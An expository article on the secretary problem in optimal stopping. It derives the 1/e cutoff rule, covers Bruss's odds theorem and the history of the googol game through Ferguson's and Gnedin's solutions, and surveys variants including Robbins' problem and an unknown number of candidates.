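# The secretary problem and the 1/e rule of optimal stopping

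## What is the secretary problem, and why is the answer 1/e?

The secretary problem, also called the marriage problem or the best-choice problem, is a puzzle in probability theory about when to stop searching. An employer has one post to fill and interviews the applicants one at a time, in random order. After each interview, the employer must either hire that applicant or reject them for good. The employer succeeds only by hiring the best applicant of the whole group. The problem belongs to optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics that studies when to act on observations that arrive one by one.

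The best strategy is to reject about the first 37% of applicants, however good they look, and then hire the first one who is better than everyone seen so far. This finds the single best applicant about 37% of the time, whether there are a hundred applicants or a billion. Both figures approximate 1/e, where e, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms. By contrast, Scientific American's *This Elegant Math Problem Helps You Find the Best Choice for Hiring* gives the example of a driver who picks one of 1,000 petrol stations at random and has a 0.1% chance of choosing the cheapest.

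The chance of choosing the best applicant does not shrink to zero as the number of applicants grows, even with the cruder rule of passing over the first half and then taking the next applicant who is better than all of them. This rule always works if the second-best applicant is in the first half and the best is in the second, because then only the best applicant can beat everyone in the first half. That happens slightly more than one time in four, however many applicants there are.

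### The six assumptions

The answer depends on exactly what the chooser knows and wants. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, listed six conditions for the simplest form:

1. There is one post.
2. The chooser knows the number of candidates, n.
3. The candidates appear one at a time in random order, and every order is equally likely.
4. The chooser could rank all the candidates from best to worst without ties, but must decide using only the relative ranks of those seen so far.
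5. A rejected candidate never comes back.
6. The payoff is 1 for choosing the best of the n candidates and 0 for choosing anyone else.

A relative rank is a candidate's place among those seen so far. The chooser might learn that the fifth candidate is second among the first five, but not how good any of the five are in absolute terms. Ferguson treats this as the defining feature of secretary problems, in which the payoff depends on the observations only through relative ranks. The payoff is all or nothing, so choosing the second best of a thousand candidates counts for no more than choosing the worst. Freeman (1983), in *The Secretary Problem and Its Extensions*, adds that a chooser who reaches the last candidate has to accept them. Changing any of these conditions can change the answer, sometimes by a lot.

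### Why the best rule is a cutoff

The lecture notes *Optimal Stopping*, which draw on a textbook chapter by Ferguson, give a short argument that making a stopping rule more elaborate doesn't help. An elaborate rule might, for example, accept the seventh candidate only if the fourth had been the worst so far.

A candidate is a record if they are better than everyone who came before. The best of all n candidates must be a record, so accepting anyone who is not a record guarantees failure. The chooser therefore has a decision to make only when a record appears.

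Suppose the candidate at position j is a record, meaning the best so far. They are the best of all n exactly when the overall best is among the first j, which has probability j/n. With 100 candidates, a record at position 10 has a 10% chance of being the best overall, and a record at position 90 has a 90% chance. The earlier candidates' relative ranks don't affect this probability, because in a random order the j-th candidate is equally likely to hold any rank from first to j-th among those seen so far, however the earlier ones compared with one another.

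Let W(j) be the chance of winning for a chooser who has passed over the first j candidates and plays optimally from there. W(j) never increases as j grows, because someone who has passed over j candidates can always pass over the next one too, so they have at least the options that would remain after j + 1.

The chance of success from accepting a record therefore rises with j, while the chance from continuing does not. If j/n is at least W(j), accepting a record is right at position j and at every later position. So the best rule is a cutoff rule, which passes over the first k candidates and then accepts the next record. The remaining step is to find the best k.

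### The success probability

The best candidate has a 1/n chance of standing at any given position j. If j is k or less, the chooser has already turned the best candidate away. If j is greater than k, the chooser reaches the best candidate only when no earlier record has ended the search. That requires the best of the first j − 1 candidates to be one of the k passed over, which has probability k/(j − 1). Multiplying by 1/n and adding over all positions from k + 1 to n gives

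success probability = (k/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + ... + 1/(n−1)).

With k = 0 the chooser takes the first candidate and wins with probability 1/n. (Ferguson writes the same formula with r, the first position at which the chooser will accept, so his r is k + 1.)

Four candidates can arrive in 24 orders, few enough to check by hand. The best candidate comes in each position in six of those orders.

- Passing over nobody wins in the 6 orders that begin with the best.
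- Passing over one wins in all 6 orders with the best in second place, in 3 of the 6 with the best third, and in 2 of the 6 with the best last. That makes 11.
- Passing over two wins in 6 orders with the best third and 4 with the best last, so 10.
- Passing over three leaves only the last candidate, who is the best in 6.

Random's *The Secretary Problem*, part of an online probability text, lists all 24 possible orders of four candidates. The best strategy is to pass over the first candidate and then take the next one who is better, which wins in 11 of the 24 orders, or about 46% of the time. If 1 is the best candidate and 4 the worst, the order 2, 4, 1, 3 wins because the chooser passes over the second best, rejects the worst and takes the best. The order 3, 2, 1, 4 loses because the chooser takes the second best before the best appears. Galvin (2019), in *The secretary problem*, gives the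 same case as an exercise with four envelopes of money, where the best plan is to open one, discard it, and keep the next one that holds more.

### The limit for large n

Put x = k/n, the fraction of candidates passed over. As n grows, the sum 1/k + ... + 1/(n−1) approaches the area under the curve 1/t between t = x and t = 1. Each term 1/j is the area of a strip 1/n wide and n/j high. The total area is −ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm (and −ln x is positive, because x is less than 1). So the success probability tends to

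−x ln x.

In *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds*, Samuels (1993) derives this curve without a sum by letting candidates arrive at random times between 0 and 1. If the chooser starts accepting at time t and the best candidate arrives at a later time z, the chooser picks that candidate with probability t/z. Averaging over z gives an overall success probability of −t ln t.

The slope of −x ln x is −ln x − 1, which is zero when ln x = −1, so x = 1/e, or about 0.368. At that point −ln x is 1, so the height of the curve is also 1/e. The optimal fraction of candidates to skip and the resulting chance of picking the best candidate are therefore both about 37 percent.

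The chance of success changes little near the optimum. Passing over half the candidates still succeeds about 35% of the time, as Samuels notes, and so does passing over a quarter. Any fraction between those two comes within little more than two percentage points of the best possible chance. Passing over only a tenth lowers the chance to 23%.

### Why the same number appears twice

Calculus gives 1/e for both the cutoff and the success probability, but the calculation doesn't show why they match. They match because, at the cutoff, accepting a record and continuing have almost the same probability of winning. Accepting a record at position k wins with probability k/n. A chooser who continues has passed over the first k candidates, as the rule prescribes, so their chance of winning is the success probability of the whole rule. That probability must therefore be close to k/n, the fraction passed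 over.

This shows that the two numbers agree, but not what they are. To find them, we can compare accepting a record at position k with waiting to accept the next record, an approach Freeman credits to the mathematician Eugene Dynkin. Accepting now wins with probability k/n. Waiting for the next record wins with probability (k/n) × (1/k + ... + 1/(n−1)), so accepting now is better when the sum is less than 1. The sum shrinks as k grows, so if accepting is better than waiting for one more record, it will also be better at every later record, and there is no need to look further ahead. For large n the sum is close to ln(n/k), which equals 1 when n/k = e.

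### Adding the odds back to one

A neater method for finding the cutoff also solves many other problems. The best candidate is always the last record, because nobody who comes later can beat them, so the chooser has to stop on the last record when it appears. Bruss (2000), in *Sum the Odds to One and Stop*, solved the general problem of stopping on the last success in a series of independent trials whose chances of success may differ.

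If a trial succeeds with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). The strategy in Bruss's odds theorem is to add up the odds from the last trial backwards until the total reaches or passes 1, and then to stop on the first success from that trial onwards. The probability of winning is this total multiplied by the product of the failure probabilities, 1 − p, of the trials included.

Take someone who rolls a die a fixed number of times and wants to announce the last six as it falls. Each roll has odds of 1/5 for a six, so five rolls bring the total to 1. The best plan is to announce the first six that falls within the last five rolls, and it works about 40% of the time. (Starting one roll earlier does equally well, a tie that occurs only when the total hits 1 exactly.)

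The proof starts with a player who waits until a chosen trial and then stops on the first success. The player wins if exactly one success occurs from that trial on. The probability of this is the sum of those trials' odds of success times the product of their probabilities of failure. Starting one trial earlier raises this probability if the odds already counted add up to less than 1, and lowers it if they add up to more. Because the trials are independent, the player can't do better by using earlier results to change the starting point.

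Records fit the theorem. The j-th candidate is a record with probability 1/j, independently of what happened before, so the odds are 1/(j − 1). Bruss remarks that, as far as he knew, nobody had used this to solve the secretary problem before 1984, even though the independence of relative ranks appears throughout the literature. For ten candidates the addition goes like this:

| Position | Odds of a record | Running total |
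|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/9 | 0.111 |
| 9 | 1/8 | 0.236 |
| 8 | 1/7 | 0.379 |
| 7 | 1/6 | 0.546 |
| 6 | 1/5 | 0.746 |
| 5 | 1/4 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1.329 |

The total exceeds 1 at position 4, so the chooser rejects the first three candidates and accepts the next record. The failure chances 3/4 × 4/5 × ... × 9/10 multiply to 3/10, so the success probability is 0.3 × 1.329, or about 0.399. At position 5 the total is just under 1, so rejecting the first four candidates is almost as good (0.3983 against 0.3987).

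The essay *Optimal Choice* works through one such sequence for a flat hunter, with overall ranks 3, 8, 4, 7, 6, 1, 10, 9, 2, 5. The hunter passes over the first three flats, the best of which ranks third. The next two are worse, so the hunter takes the sixth, which beats everything so far and is the best of the ten. In 100,000 simulated hunts, the rule found the best flat 39.9% of the time.

Random's calculations show how the exact answers approach the limit:

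| Candidates, n | Number to pass over, k | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.433 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.399 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.384 |
| 50 | 18 | 0.374 |
| 100 | 37 | 0.371 |

The probability of winning with the best rule falls towards 1/e as the number of candidates grows, but never reaches it. Bruss (2003), in *A Note on Bounds for the Odds Theorem of Optimal Stopping*, proved more generally that the best rule wins with probability above 1/e in every last-success problem whose odds add up to at least 1, and that no greater lower bound holds for all such problems. A greater bound is possible when the number of trials and the start of the stopping region are known. Kabaeva, Logachov and Yambartsev (2025), in *Bounds for the Success Probability in the Odds Theorem*, derived one that is about 0.397 for the secretary problem with ten candidates, just under the true probability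 of 0.399.

### Three ways the search can end

With many candidates, each one after the cutoff has only a small chance of being a record, and the expected number of these records is about 1. Their number therefore very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. When the expected number is 1, the probability of no records is 1/e, the probability of exactly one is also 1/e, and the probability of two or more is 1 − 2/e.

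If there is exactly one record after the cutoff, the chooser takes it and has the best candidate. This is the 37% success.

If the best candidate was in the group passed over, nobody better comes along and the chooser is left with the last candidate. This also happens 37% of the time. It is a poor result, because the last candidate is then equally likely to hold any rank except first, and so on average comes from the middle of the field.

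In the other 26% of cases there are two or more records, and the chooser takes the first of them before the best applicant appears. The loss is usually smaller here, and in about half of these cases the person chosen is the second best of all. In an example from the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *The Secretary Problem*, a manager with 50 applicants passes over the first 18 and hires the 28th, who beats all of those and turns out to be second best of the 50.

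### When 1/e gives the exact cutoff

The best cutoff k is close to n/e, but rounding n/e to the nearest whole number can miss it by one. For ten candidates, n/e is about 3.68, which rounds to 4, but the best k is 3. Sánchez Galán proved in *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e* (June 2026) that a fraction close to 1/e gives the exact cutoff for certain values of n.

The fractions come from writing 1/e as a continued fraction, a nest of fractions within fractions:

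1/e = 1/(2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 1/(1 + ...)))).

Cutting off the continued fraction at successive levels gives the convergents of 1/e, which are unusually accurate approximations for the size of their denominators: 1/2, 1/3, 3/8, 4/11, 7/19, 32/87 and so on. By the theorem, if p/q is a convergent with q at least 3, the best rule for q candidates is to pass over exactly the first p. This means passing over 3 of 8 candidates, 4 of 11, or 32 of 87. Julian Havil had pointed out the pattern in a 2003 book on Euler's constant, but it had remained unproved. The denominator 2 is an exception only because there is no single best rule for two candidates, since taking the first and taking the second both win half the time.

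The proof starts from the fact that the best cutoff k is the one for which 1/(k+1) + ... + 1/(n−1) is below 1 but adding 1/k takes it above 1. Sánchez Galán bounds each reciprocal above and below by logarithms, chosen so that nearly all the terms cancel in a long sum, leaving a condition on n/e alone. A whole number k is certain to be the best cutoff if n/e is less than about 0.58 above it or less than about 0.21 below it. For a convergent p/q of 1/e with q at least 3, q/e is always within 1/8 of p, so p is the best cutoff for q candidates. For ten candidates, n/e is about 3.68, which is 0.68 above 3 and 0.32 below 4. Both distances are outside the limits, so one has to add up the reciprocals to find that the best cutoff is 3.

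## Who solved the secretary problem?

Ferguson concluded in 1989 that nobody had solved the secretary problem as it first appeared in print, although mathematicians had been publishing solutions for almost thirty years. In that version, the chooser sees actual numbers written by an opponent, and nobody had fully worked out whether seeing them helps.

### From word of mouth to print

The problem spread by word of mouth for about a decade before anyone published it. The mathematician Merrill Flood remembered presenting a version called the fiancé problem at a conference on logistics at George Washington University in January 1950. Herbert Robbins recalled discussing it at Columbia University in 1953–54. Frederick Mosteller heard it in 1955 from Andrew Gleason, who said he had heard it from someone else. Ferguson was working on extensions in the summer of 1959. Much of this history relies on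 memory (Flood gave his account in 1988), so who posed the problem first remains uncertain.

The secretary problem reached print in Martin Gardner's *Mathematical Games* column in the February 1960 issue of *Scientific American*. Gardner (1960) presented it as a betting game called googol and credited it to John Fox of the Minneapolis-Honeywell Regulator Company and Gerald Marnie of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had devised it in 1958. The March issue outlined a solution by Leo Moser and J. R. Pounder of the University of Alberta. When he reprinted the puzzle in *New Mathematical Diversions*, Gardner (1995) added that some readers had met the problem before 1958, but that he could find no earlier publication.

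Dennis Lindley seems to have been the first to solve the secretary problem in a scientific journal, in 1961. He also allowed the payoff to be any function of the chosen candidate's rank, which covers a chooser who wants the best possible rank on average. He left open how well that chooser does when there are very many candidates, and Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and Samuels answered that question in 1964.

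Eugene Dynkin's 1963 paper introduced a general theory that treats the search as a Markov process, one whose future depends only on its present state. In the secretary problem, the state is the position of the latest record, because nothing else about the past affects what comes next. Dynkin showed that the chooser need only compare stopping now with stopping at the next record, which is the shortcut used above to find the cutoff. Gusein-Zade (2024) writes in *The Fastidious Bride* that Dynkin also presented the problem at his seminar in 1965. The chooser in that version is a princess with 1,000 suitors, all princes too proud to come back.

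In 1966 John Gilbert and Mosteller published a paper that extended the problem in several ways. They allowed the chooser several picks, or counted the second best as a success too. They also solved the version in which the chooser sees each candidate's value and knows the distribution it comes from, which raises the chance of success to about 58%. Ferguson thought this paper, more than the others, foreshadowed the many variants that began to appear in 1972.

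### Cayley's lottery and Kepler's courtship

Ferguson also found two possible forerunners from further back. The first is a lottery problem that the English mathematician Arthur Cayley published in 1875. A player draws one of n tickets, whose values are known in advance, and may keep it or draw again from the rest, up to a fixed number of draws. The player receives the value of the last ticket drawn.

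Cayley solved this by working backwards from the final draw. Suppose the tickets are worth £1, £2, £3 and £4 and the player may draw twice. If the first ticket is worth £2, the other three average £2.67, so the player should draw again. If it is worth £3, the other three average only £2.33, so the player should keep it. The best plan is therefore to keep the £3 or £4 ticket and otherwise draw again, which wins about £3.17 on average, compared with £2.50 from a single draw.

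As in the secretary problem, the player cannot go back to an earlier ticket. But the lottery pays by value rather than relative rank, so the £3 ticket is worth three quarters as much as the £4 one. This puts the lottery outside Ferguson's definition of a secretary problem. It belongs with problems such as when to accept an offer for a house, which have an equally large literature.

The other forerunner is the astronomer Johannes Kepler, whose first wife died in 1611. He spent nearly two years choosing a second from eleven candidates and married the fifth. For eleven candidates, the best cutoff rule happens to be to pass over the first four and accept the next one who is better than all those before her, so the fifth was the first woman he could have chosen under it.

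Kepler was not following any such rule, though, and Ferguson jokes that much more research is needed to clarify which problem he was solving. Kepler was strongly attracted to the fifth candidate, but his friends objected that she was an orphan without rank or dowry and persuaded him to propose to the fourth instead. She refused because he had waited too long. His proposal shows that he plainly thought he could go back to someone he had passed over. He continued his search after her refusal, which suggests that he was willing to accept someone other than the best candidate. He interviewed all eleven women before he was done, and his eventual marriage was a success.

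### The game of googol

With Cayley and Kepler ruled out, Ferguson proposed that historians treat the problem Gardner printed as the secretary problem. In Gardner's version, a game called googol, one person writes a different positive number on each of as many slips of paper as they like. The numbers can range from small fractions to a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) or more. Someone shuffles the slips face down, and the chooser then turns them over one at a time, trying to stop at the largest number.

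The game makes a good bet because most people badly underestimate the chooser's chances. In *Knowing When to Stop*, the mathematician Theodore Hill describes how his friend John Elton played it in a US Air Force barracks during the Vietnam era. Elton had his fellow airmen write 100 numbers, took ten dollars when he found the highest and paid one dollar when he didn't. He lost nearly two thirds of the games but still made about three dollars a game on average.

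Googol is a secretary problem by Ferguson's definition, since only the largest number wins and its size doesn't affect the prize. But it breaks one of the six conditions of the standard problem, because the chooser sees the numbers themselves and could use them to decide when to stop. It also has an opponent, who presumably wants to make the task as hard as possible.

Gardner wrote that a little reflection would show the sizes of the numbers to be irrelevant, and Samuels points out that the March 1960 solution took this for granted. The sizes are irrelevant to the cutoff rule, which ignores them and so guarantees the chooser the same chance of winning whatever numbers the opponent writes. But a chooser who looks at the sizes can sometimes do better. In an example Gardner himself gave, the slips are ten dollar bills and the numbers are their serial numbers, so a first bill whose number begins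 with 9 is worth keeping.

Two questions remain. The first is whether a chooser who uses the numbers can guarantee a better chance of winning than the cutoff rule does. The second is whether the opponent can write numbers so that even a chooser who knows the opponent's method gains nothing from seeing them.

The opponent has to hide some information about how the numbers are chosen, for example by first drawing a secret range and then drawing the numbers from within it. The obvious methods reveal too much to the chooser. If the numbers are always 1 to n, the chooser waits for n and wins every time. If they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a chooser who knows that distribution has the 58% chance of winning that Gilbert and Mosteller found.

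An opponent who hides part of the distribution cannot always hold the chooser to a 1/e chance of winning. In 1980, Joseph Petruccelli studied numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread and an unknown centre. With many slips, the chooser can learn the centre from the numbers and again win 58% of the time, so hiding it gains the opponent nothing. The opponent does better with numbers spread evenly over an interval of length 1 in an unknown place, but the chooser can still win about 43.5% of the time.

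T. J. Stewart had already done better in 1978 by hiding both ends of the interval, which he drew at random in a way that allowed for enormous ranges. As the number of slips grows, the chooser's best chance falls to 1/e, but for a fixed number of slips it stays above the cutoff rule's chance. In 1981 Stephen Samuels proved that, for any number of slips, no way of using the numbers can guarantee a better chance than the cutoff rule does, even if the chooser knows that they are drawn uniformly from some interval.

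This answered the first question, and Ferguson credited Samuels with the harder half of the problem. But nobody had found a method the opponent could use with, say, ten slips to limit every possible chooser's chance of winning. Ferguson therefore answered the question in his title with "Nobody".

### Ferguson's solution

Ferguson then solved the other half himself, with a simpler version of Stewart's idea. The opponent draws a secret upper limit θ, always greater than 1, and then picks each number evenly at random between 0 and θ. The limit comes from a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that θ exceeds a value t is

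t^(−α), for t above 1,

where α is a small positive number set by the opponent. The smaller α is, the more the limits vary. With α = 0.01, one limit in ten is larger than a googol.

If the largest number on the first j slips is m, and m is above 1, the limit θ must be at least m. Because the chooser started with a Pareto distribution for θ, the revised beliefs are also Pareto, with m as the new minimum and α + j in place of α. Someone whose largest number after j slips is 5 therefore has the same beliefs about θ, apart from the scale, as someone whose largest is five million.

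For a given θ, each remaining number falls below m with probability m/θ, so all n − j of them do with probability (m/θ)^(n−j). Averaging this over the possible values of θ gives

chance that m is the largest of all = (α + j)/(α + n).

The formula does not depend on m, so as long as the largest number so far is above 1, its size does not help predict whether a larger one is coming. The formula is also very close to j/n, the chance that a record at position j is the best in the ordinary secretary problem.

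The rest of the argument is the same as in the ordinary problem, and the best rule is again a cutoff. Passing over k slips wins with probability

(α + k)/(α + n) × (1/(α+k) + 1/(α+k+1) + ... + 1/(α+n−1)),

and as α falls to 0 this becomes the formula for the ordinary problem.

Numbers below 1 need separate treatment because they do give the chooser useful information. The limit is always above 1, so a very small record will probably not stay the largest for long. Ferguson handled this by awarding the chooser a free win whenever every number is 1 or less. That happens with probability α/(α + n), which also falls to 0 as α shrinks. With ten slips and α = 0.01, a chooser who knows the whole method and sees every number wins at most about 40.0% of the time, against 39.9% for the cutoff rule. The opponent can make this difference as small as they like by reducing α further.

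Stewart and Samuels had missed this simpler method because they were also studying other payoffs, for which they needed a broader family of distributions that doesn't include Ferguson's. As his article was going to press, Ferguson learned that two Soviet mathematicians, B. A. Berezovskiy and A. V. Gnedin, had come closer. In a Russian book of 1984, they had used the same Pareto limit and derived the same (α + j)/(α + n), but only to prove Stewart's result for large numbers of slips.

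### Closing the last gap

Ferguson's opponent can come arbitrarily close to making the numbers useless, but can't make them completely useless, because there is no Pareto distribution with α equal to 0. In a comment printed with the article, Samuels asked whether any other method could ensure that no chooser beats the cutoff rule. He showed that no method can do this with two slips. Silverman and Nadas then found a method that works for three, in which the secret limit sometimes falls below 1. Samuels later wrote that their result surprised many people.

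In *A Solution to the Game of Googol* (1994), Gnedin, who had co-written the Russian book, constructed one for every number of slips above two. *On Three Topics of the Secretary Problem* (Tamaki, 2017) gives the formula. The opponent first draws the largest number, M, which is equally likely to be above or below 1. For t above 1, the probability that M exceeds t is ½t^(−ε), where ε is a small positive number, and the probability that M is below 1/t is the same. The opponent then picks the other numbers uniformly at random between 0 and M and shuffles the slips.

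The sizes of the numbers still give the chooser a little information under this recipe. The chance that the largest of the first j numbers is the largest of all lies between (j − ε)/(n − ε) and (j + ε)/(n + ε), depending on its size. But in the ordinary problem with three or more slips, either accepting a record or continuing always has a better chance of success by some margin. If ε is small enough, the information never changes which choice is better.

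### Why two slips are different

With two slips, taking the first and taking the second both win half the time, so even a slight hint about which number is larger helps. Gardner wrote that the chance of winning with two slips is obviously 1/2, but a chooser who looks at the number can always do better.

Hill credits the statistician David Blackwell with discovering how to pick the larger of two unknown numbers more than half the time. Before turning over a slip, the chooser draws a random number R from a bell curve. If the first slip shows more than R, the chooser keeps it, and otherwise takes the other slip. When R is below both numbers, the chooser always keeps the first slip, and when R is above both, the chooser always switches. In either case the chance of winning is one half. When R falls between the numbers, the chooser keeps the first slip if it is the larger and switches if it is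 the smaller, and so always wins. A bell curve gives some probability to every interval, so the overall chance of winning is always above one half. For the numbers 1 and π, with R drawn from the standard bell curve centred on 0, the chance is more than 57%.

Hill notes that an opponent who knows the chooser is using this bell curve can cut the advantage by writing numbers very close together. Gnedin (2016), in *Guess the Larger Number*, warns that closeness alone is not a good strategy. An opponent who always writes a multiple of 3 and the next whole number, such as 6 and 7, will lose every game to a chooser who has noticed the pattern. The opponent needs the odds that the second number is larger to be about even after the chooser sees the first.

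Suppose the opponent may use only whole numbers from 1 to 100. Gnedin shows that the opponent's best method is to pick one of the 99 pairs of neighbouring numbers at random, including 1 and 2. A chooser who sees 1 knows to switch, but leaving it out wouldn't help the opponent, because 2 would then be the lowest number in play and would reveal the answer just as surely. The same reasoning would rule out every number in turn. With random neighbouring pairs, a chooser who sees 40 can't tell whether the other number is 39 or 41. Only 1 and 100 reveal the answer, so the chooser's chance of winning is at most 50.5%. The chooser can guarantee that chance by picking a threshold at random from 2 to 100 and keeping any number at or above it.

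Widening the range brings the figure closer to 50%. With no limit on the numbers, the opponent can make the chooser's advantage as small as they like, but no method of writing the numbers removes it entirely.

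## How does the best rule change when the assumptions change?

Under Ferguson's six conditions, an employer gains nothing from hiring the second best of a hundred applicants. Most employers would gain a good deal, and accounting for this changes the cutoff substantially.

### When the payoff is the candidate's value

In J. Neil Bearden's 2006 model, each candidate has a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the chooser receives the value of the person they accept. The chooser learns only whether each candidate is the best so far. The best rule is still a cutoff, but the chooser passes over only about the first √n candidates.

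To see why, suppose first that the candidates never run out. The best of the first k has an expected value of k/(k+1), which is 1/(k+1) below the maximum of 1. The next record is equally likely to fall anywhere between that best value and 1, so on average it halves the gap, to 1/(2(k+1)).

With only n candidates, there is a k/n chance that the best of them is among the first k and no later record appears. The chooser then has to take the last candidate, who is worth on average exactly 1/2 less than the next record would have been. This gives

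expected value = 1 − 1/(2(k+1)) − k/(2n).

A longer look raises the standard, which shrinks the first deduction, but it also makes it more likely that the chooser ends up with the last candidate. The two deductions together are smallest when k + 1 = √n. For 100 candidates, that means passing over 9:

| | Pass over 9 | Pass over 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.905 | 0.802 |
| Chance of choosing the best | 22% | 37% |
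| Chance that no later record appears | 9% | 37% |

The 1/e rule does worse here because it often leaves the chooser with the last candidate. Its expected value stays below 1 − 1/(2e), or about 0.816, however many candidates there are. The expected value under the √n rule approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows.

### When the payoff is the candidate's rank

Bearden's chooser can't tell a candidate who is nearly the best so far from a very poor one. A chooser who sees every relative rank can, and so can accept the second or third best so far when few candidates remain. The best rule does this when the goal is to minimize the average rank of the chosen candidate, where the best candidate has rank 1.

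Someone who ranks j-th among the first share t of the candidates will finish, on average, at about rank j/t overall. The best of the first half, for example, finishes second on average. The chooser should accept a candidate when j/t is lower than the average rank they can expect from continuing. As the search goes on, j/t falls for any given relative rank and the prospects from continuing get worse, so the standard loosens. For large n, the equations that Samuels sets out give these stages:

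| Share of candidates seen | Whom to accept |
|---|---|
| Up to 26% | Nobody |
| 26% to 45% | The best so far |
| 45% to 56% | Either of the best two so far |
| 56% to 64% | Any of the best three so far |
| 64% to 69% | Any of the best four so far |

The chooser keeps lowering the standard in this way until the end. The share of candidates seen when the chooser starts to accept any of the best j + 1 so far is ((j+2)/j)^(1/(j+1)) times the share for the best j. Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and Samuels proved in 1964 that the least possible expected rank tends to the product of all these factors, about 3.87. The first stage gives the same number, because accepting a record and continuing are equally good when the chooser has seen 25.8% of the candidates, and a record at that point has an expected final rank of 1/0.258, or 3.87.

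With this rule, the chooser gets someone who ranks about fourth on average, even among a million candidates. With 100 candidates, the 1/e rule gives an average rank of about 20, and passing over the first 9 gives about 10. If Bearden's chooser could see all the relative ranks, the same rule would raise the expected value for 100 candidates to at least 0.96. The √n rule is therefore best only when the chooser can tell whether each candidate is the best so far but not how the candidates otherwise rank.

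### When the chooser can see values

In the standard problem, the chooser spends more than a third of the search learning what a good candidate looks like. Someone who sees each candidate's value and knows the distribution of values can skip this stage. Gilbert and Mosteller solved this full-information problem, in which the chance of success approaches about 0.580 as the number of candidates grows.

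Suppose again that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Any other continuous distribution reduces to this one if we replace each value with the share of the population below it. When m candidates remain, a record of value x is the best overall with probability x^m, the chance that every later candidate falls below x.

With one candidate left, accepting the record wins with probability x and continuing wins with probability 1 − x, so the chooser should accept anything above 1/2. With two left, accepting wins with probability x². Continuing wins if exactly one of the two beats x, and half the time if both do, so its probability is

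2x(1 − x) + ½(1 − x)².

This equals x² when x is about 0.690. With three candidates, the chooser therefore accepts the first if their value is above 0.690, accepts the second if their value is a record and above 0.5, and otherwise takes the third. *The Memoryless Best-Choice Problem* (Gnedin and Carreira, 2026) reports that this rule wins 68.4% of the time, compared with 50% for a chooser who sees only relative ranks. It also shows that a chooser who forgets every earlier value, and so can't tell whether a candidate is a record, still wins 68.0% of the time with three candidates.

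The threshold falls as the search goes on because fewer candidates remain who could beat the current one. When the number of candidates still to come, m, is large, the threshold is about 1 − 0.804/m. The first of 100 candidates needs a value of about 0.992 to be accepted, while the best candidate so far with ten still to come needs only about 0.92.

The advantage of full information is even larger when choosing the second best also counts as a success. *On optimal stopping problems with full information and rank-dependent reward* (Goldenshluger and Malinovsky, 2026) reports that with 1,000 candidates, the chance of getting one of the best two is 80%, compared with 57% from relative ranks alone.

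In the game of googol, a chooser who knows only the general shape of the distribution can have a limiting chance of success anywhere from 0.368 to 0.580. The chance depends on how precisely the chooser can estimate from the early candidates where the top values lie. With a bell curve, every candidate improves the estimate of its centre and spread, and the error soon becomes much smaller than the typical gap between the best and second best.

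Seeing the values helps much less when they are spread evenly over an interval with unknown ends. The highest value so far is the best guide to the upper end, but it falls short of that end by about as much as the top candidates differ from one another. Knowing the width of the interval raises the chance of choosing the best candidate to 43.5%, because the upper end can't be more than one width above the lowest value so far.

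### Robbins' problem

Two goals and two levels of information make four problems, and Bruss (2005), in *What Is Known About Robbins' Problem?*, sets them out in a two-by-two pattern. These are the limits for large n:

| Goal | Relative ranks only | Values and distribution known |
|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of the best | 0.368 | 0.580 |
| Lowest expected rank | 3.87 | Between 1.908 and 2.327 |

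The bottom right-hand corner is Robbins' problem. Herbert Robbins presented it at a conference in Amherst, Massachusetts, in June 1990 and said, "I should like to see this problem solved before I die". He died in 2001, and the exact limit is still unknown.

A simple rule comes close to the upper bound. It ignores earlier candidates and accepts the k-th if their value is within 2/(n − k + 2) of the maximum possible value. The chosen candidate's expected rank is never above 7/3, or about 2.33. The best rule is much harder to find because it depends on every value seen so far.

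Suppose the best value so far is 0.95. If the other earlier values are all below 0.5, a later candidate worth 0.9 will rank second among those seen. If four of them lie between 0.9 and 0.95, the same candidate will rank sixth, so continuing is worth less. In the full-information problem of finding the single best candidate, those four values wouldn't matter, because the highest is the only earlier value that affects the decision.

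Three papers from the second half of 2026 made progress without finding the limit. *Algorithms for Robbins' Problem using Markov Decision Processes* (Brice, Bruss and colleagues, August 2026) reports that exact values were known only for up to four candidates, and gives approximations for up to 100. It finds that remembering just the best two or three earlier values gives results close to those from remembering the whole history.

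In October, Goldenshluger and Malinovsky derived a recursion that gives the form of the best rule for any number of candidates. The recursion uses every earlier value, so a desktop computer took about four hours to approximate the answer for seven candidates. For ten candidates, they put the lowest expected rank at about 1.79. To save time, they also tried keeping only the best three or five values, but this did worse than rules that keep none.

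In *Low-dimensional optimal stopping with rank-dependent loss*, Gnedin and Carreira (2026) wrote that the best rule still depends on the whole history even in the limit, and that nobody should expect a neat formula.

### When the number of candidates is unknown

The 1/e rule tells the chooser to pass over a share of n, which is impossible without knowing n. One solution is to treat n as random. Suppose it is equally likely to be any whole number up to a known maximum, a case that Presman and Sonin studied in 1972. If the chooser passes over a share x of the maximum, averaging over the possible values of n gives a success probability of about

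½x(ln x)².

The chance of success is highest at x = 1/e², so the chooser should pass over about 13.5% of the maximum number of candidates, and succeeds only 27% of the time. With some other distributions of n, the chance of success approaches zero. For a chooser who wants a low expected rank instead, Samuels reports that when n is equally likely to be any number up to the maximum, the lowest possible expected rank grows without limit as the maximum rises.

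In 1984 Bruss gave a rule that uses arrival times, so the chooser doesn't need to know how many candidates will come. Each candidate arrives independently at a time drawn from the same distribution, which the chooser knows. The chooser rejects everyone until the time by which a fraction 1/e of the candidates is expected to have arrived, then accepts the next one who is better than all earlier candidates. This 1/e-law gives a success probability of at least 1/e for any number of candidates, as long as there is at least one.

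The proof measures time by the expected share of arrivals, so the wait ends at 1/e. When the best candidate arrives at a later time z, the chance of success is (1/e)/z if anyone else arrived before z, as in Samuels's derivation of the curve −x ln x. If nobody else did, the chooser is certain to accept the best candidate. The overall chance is therefore at least that curve's value at 1/e, which is also 1/e. The exact probability is 63% for a single candidate and 43% for two, and it falls towards 37% as the number of candidates grows.

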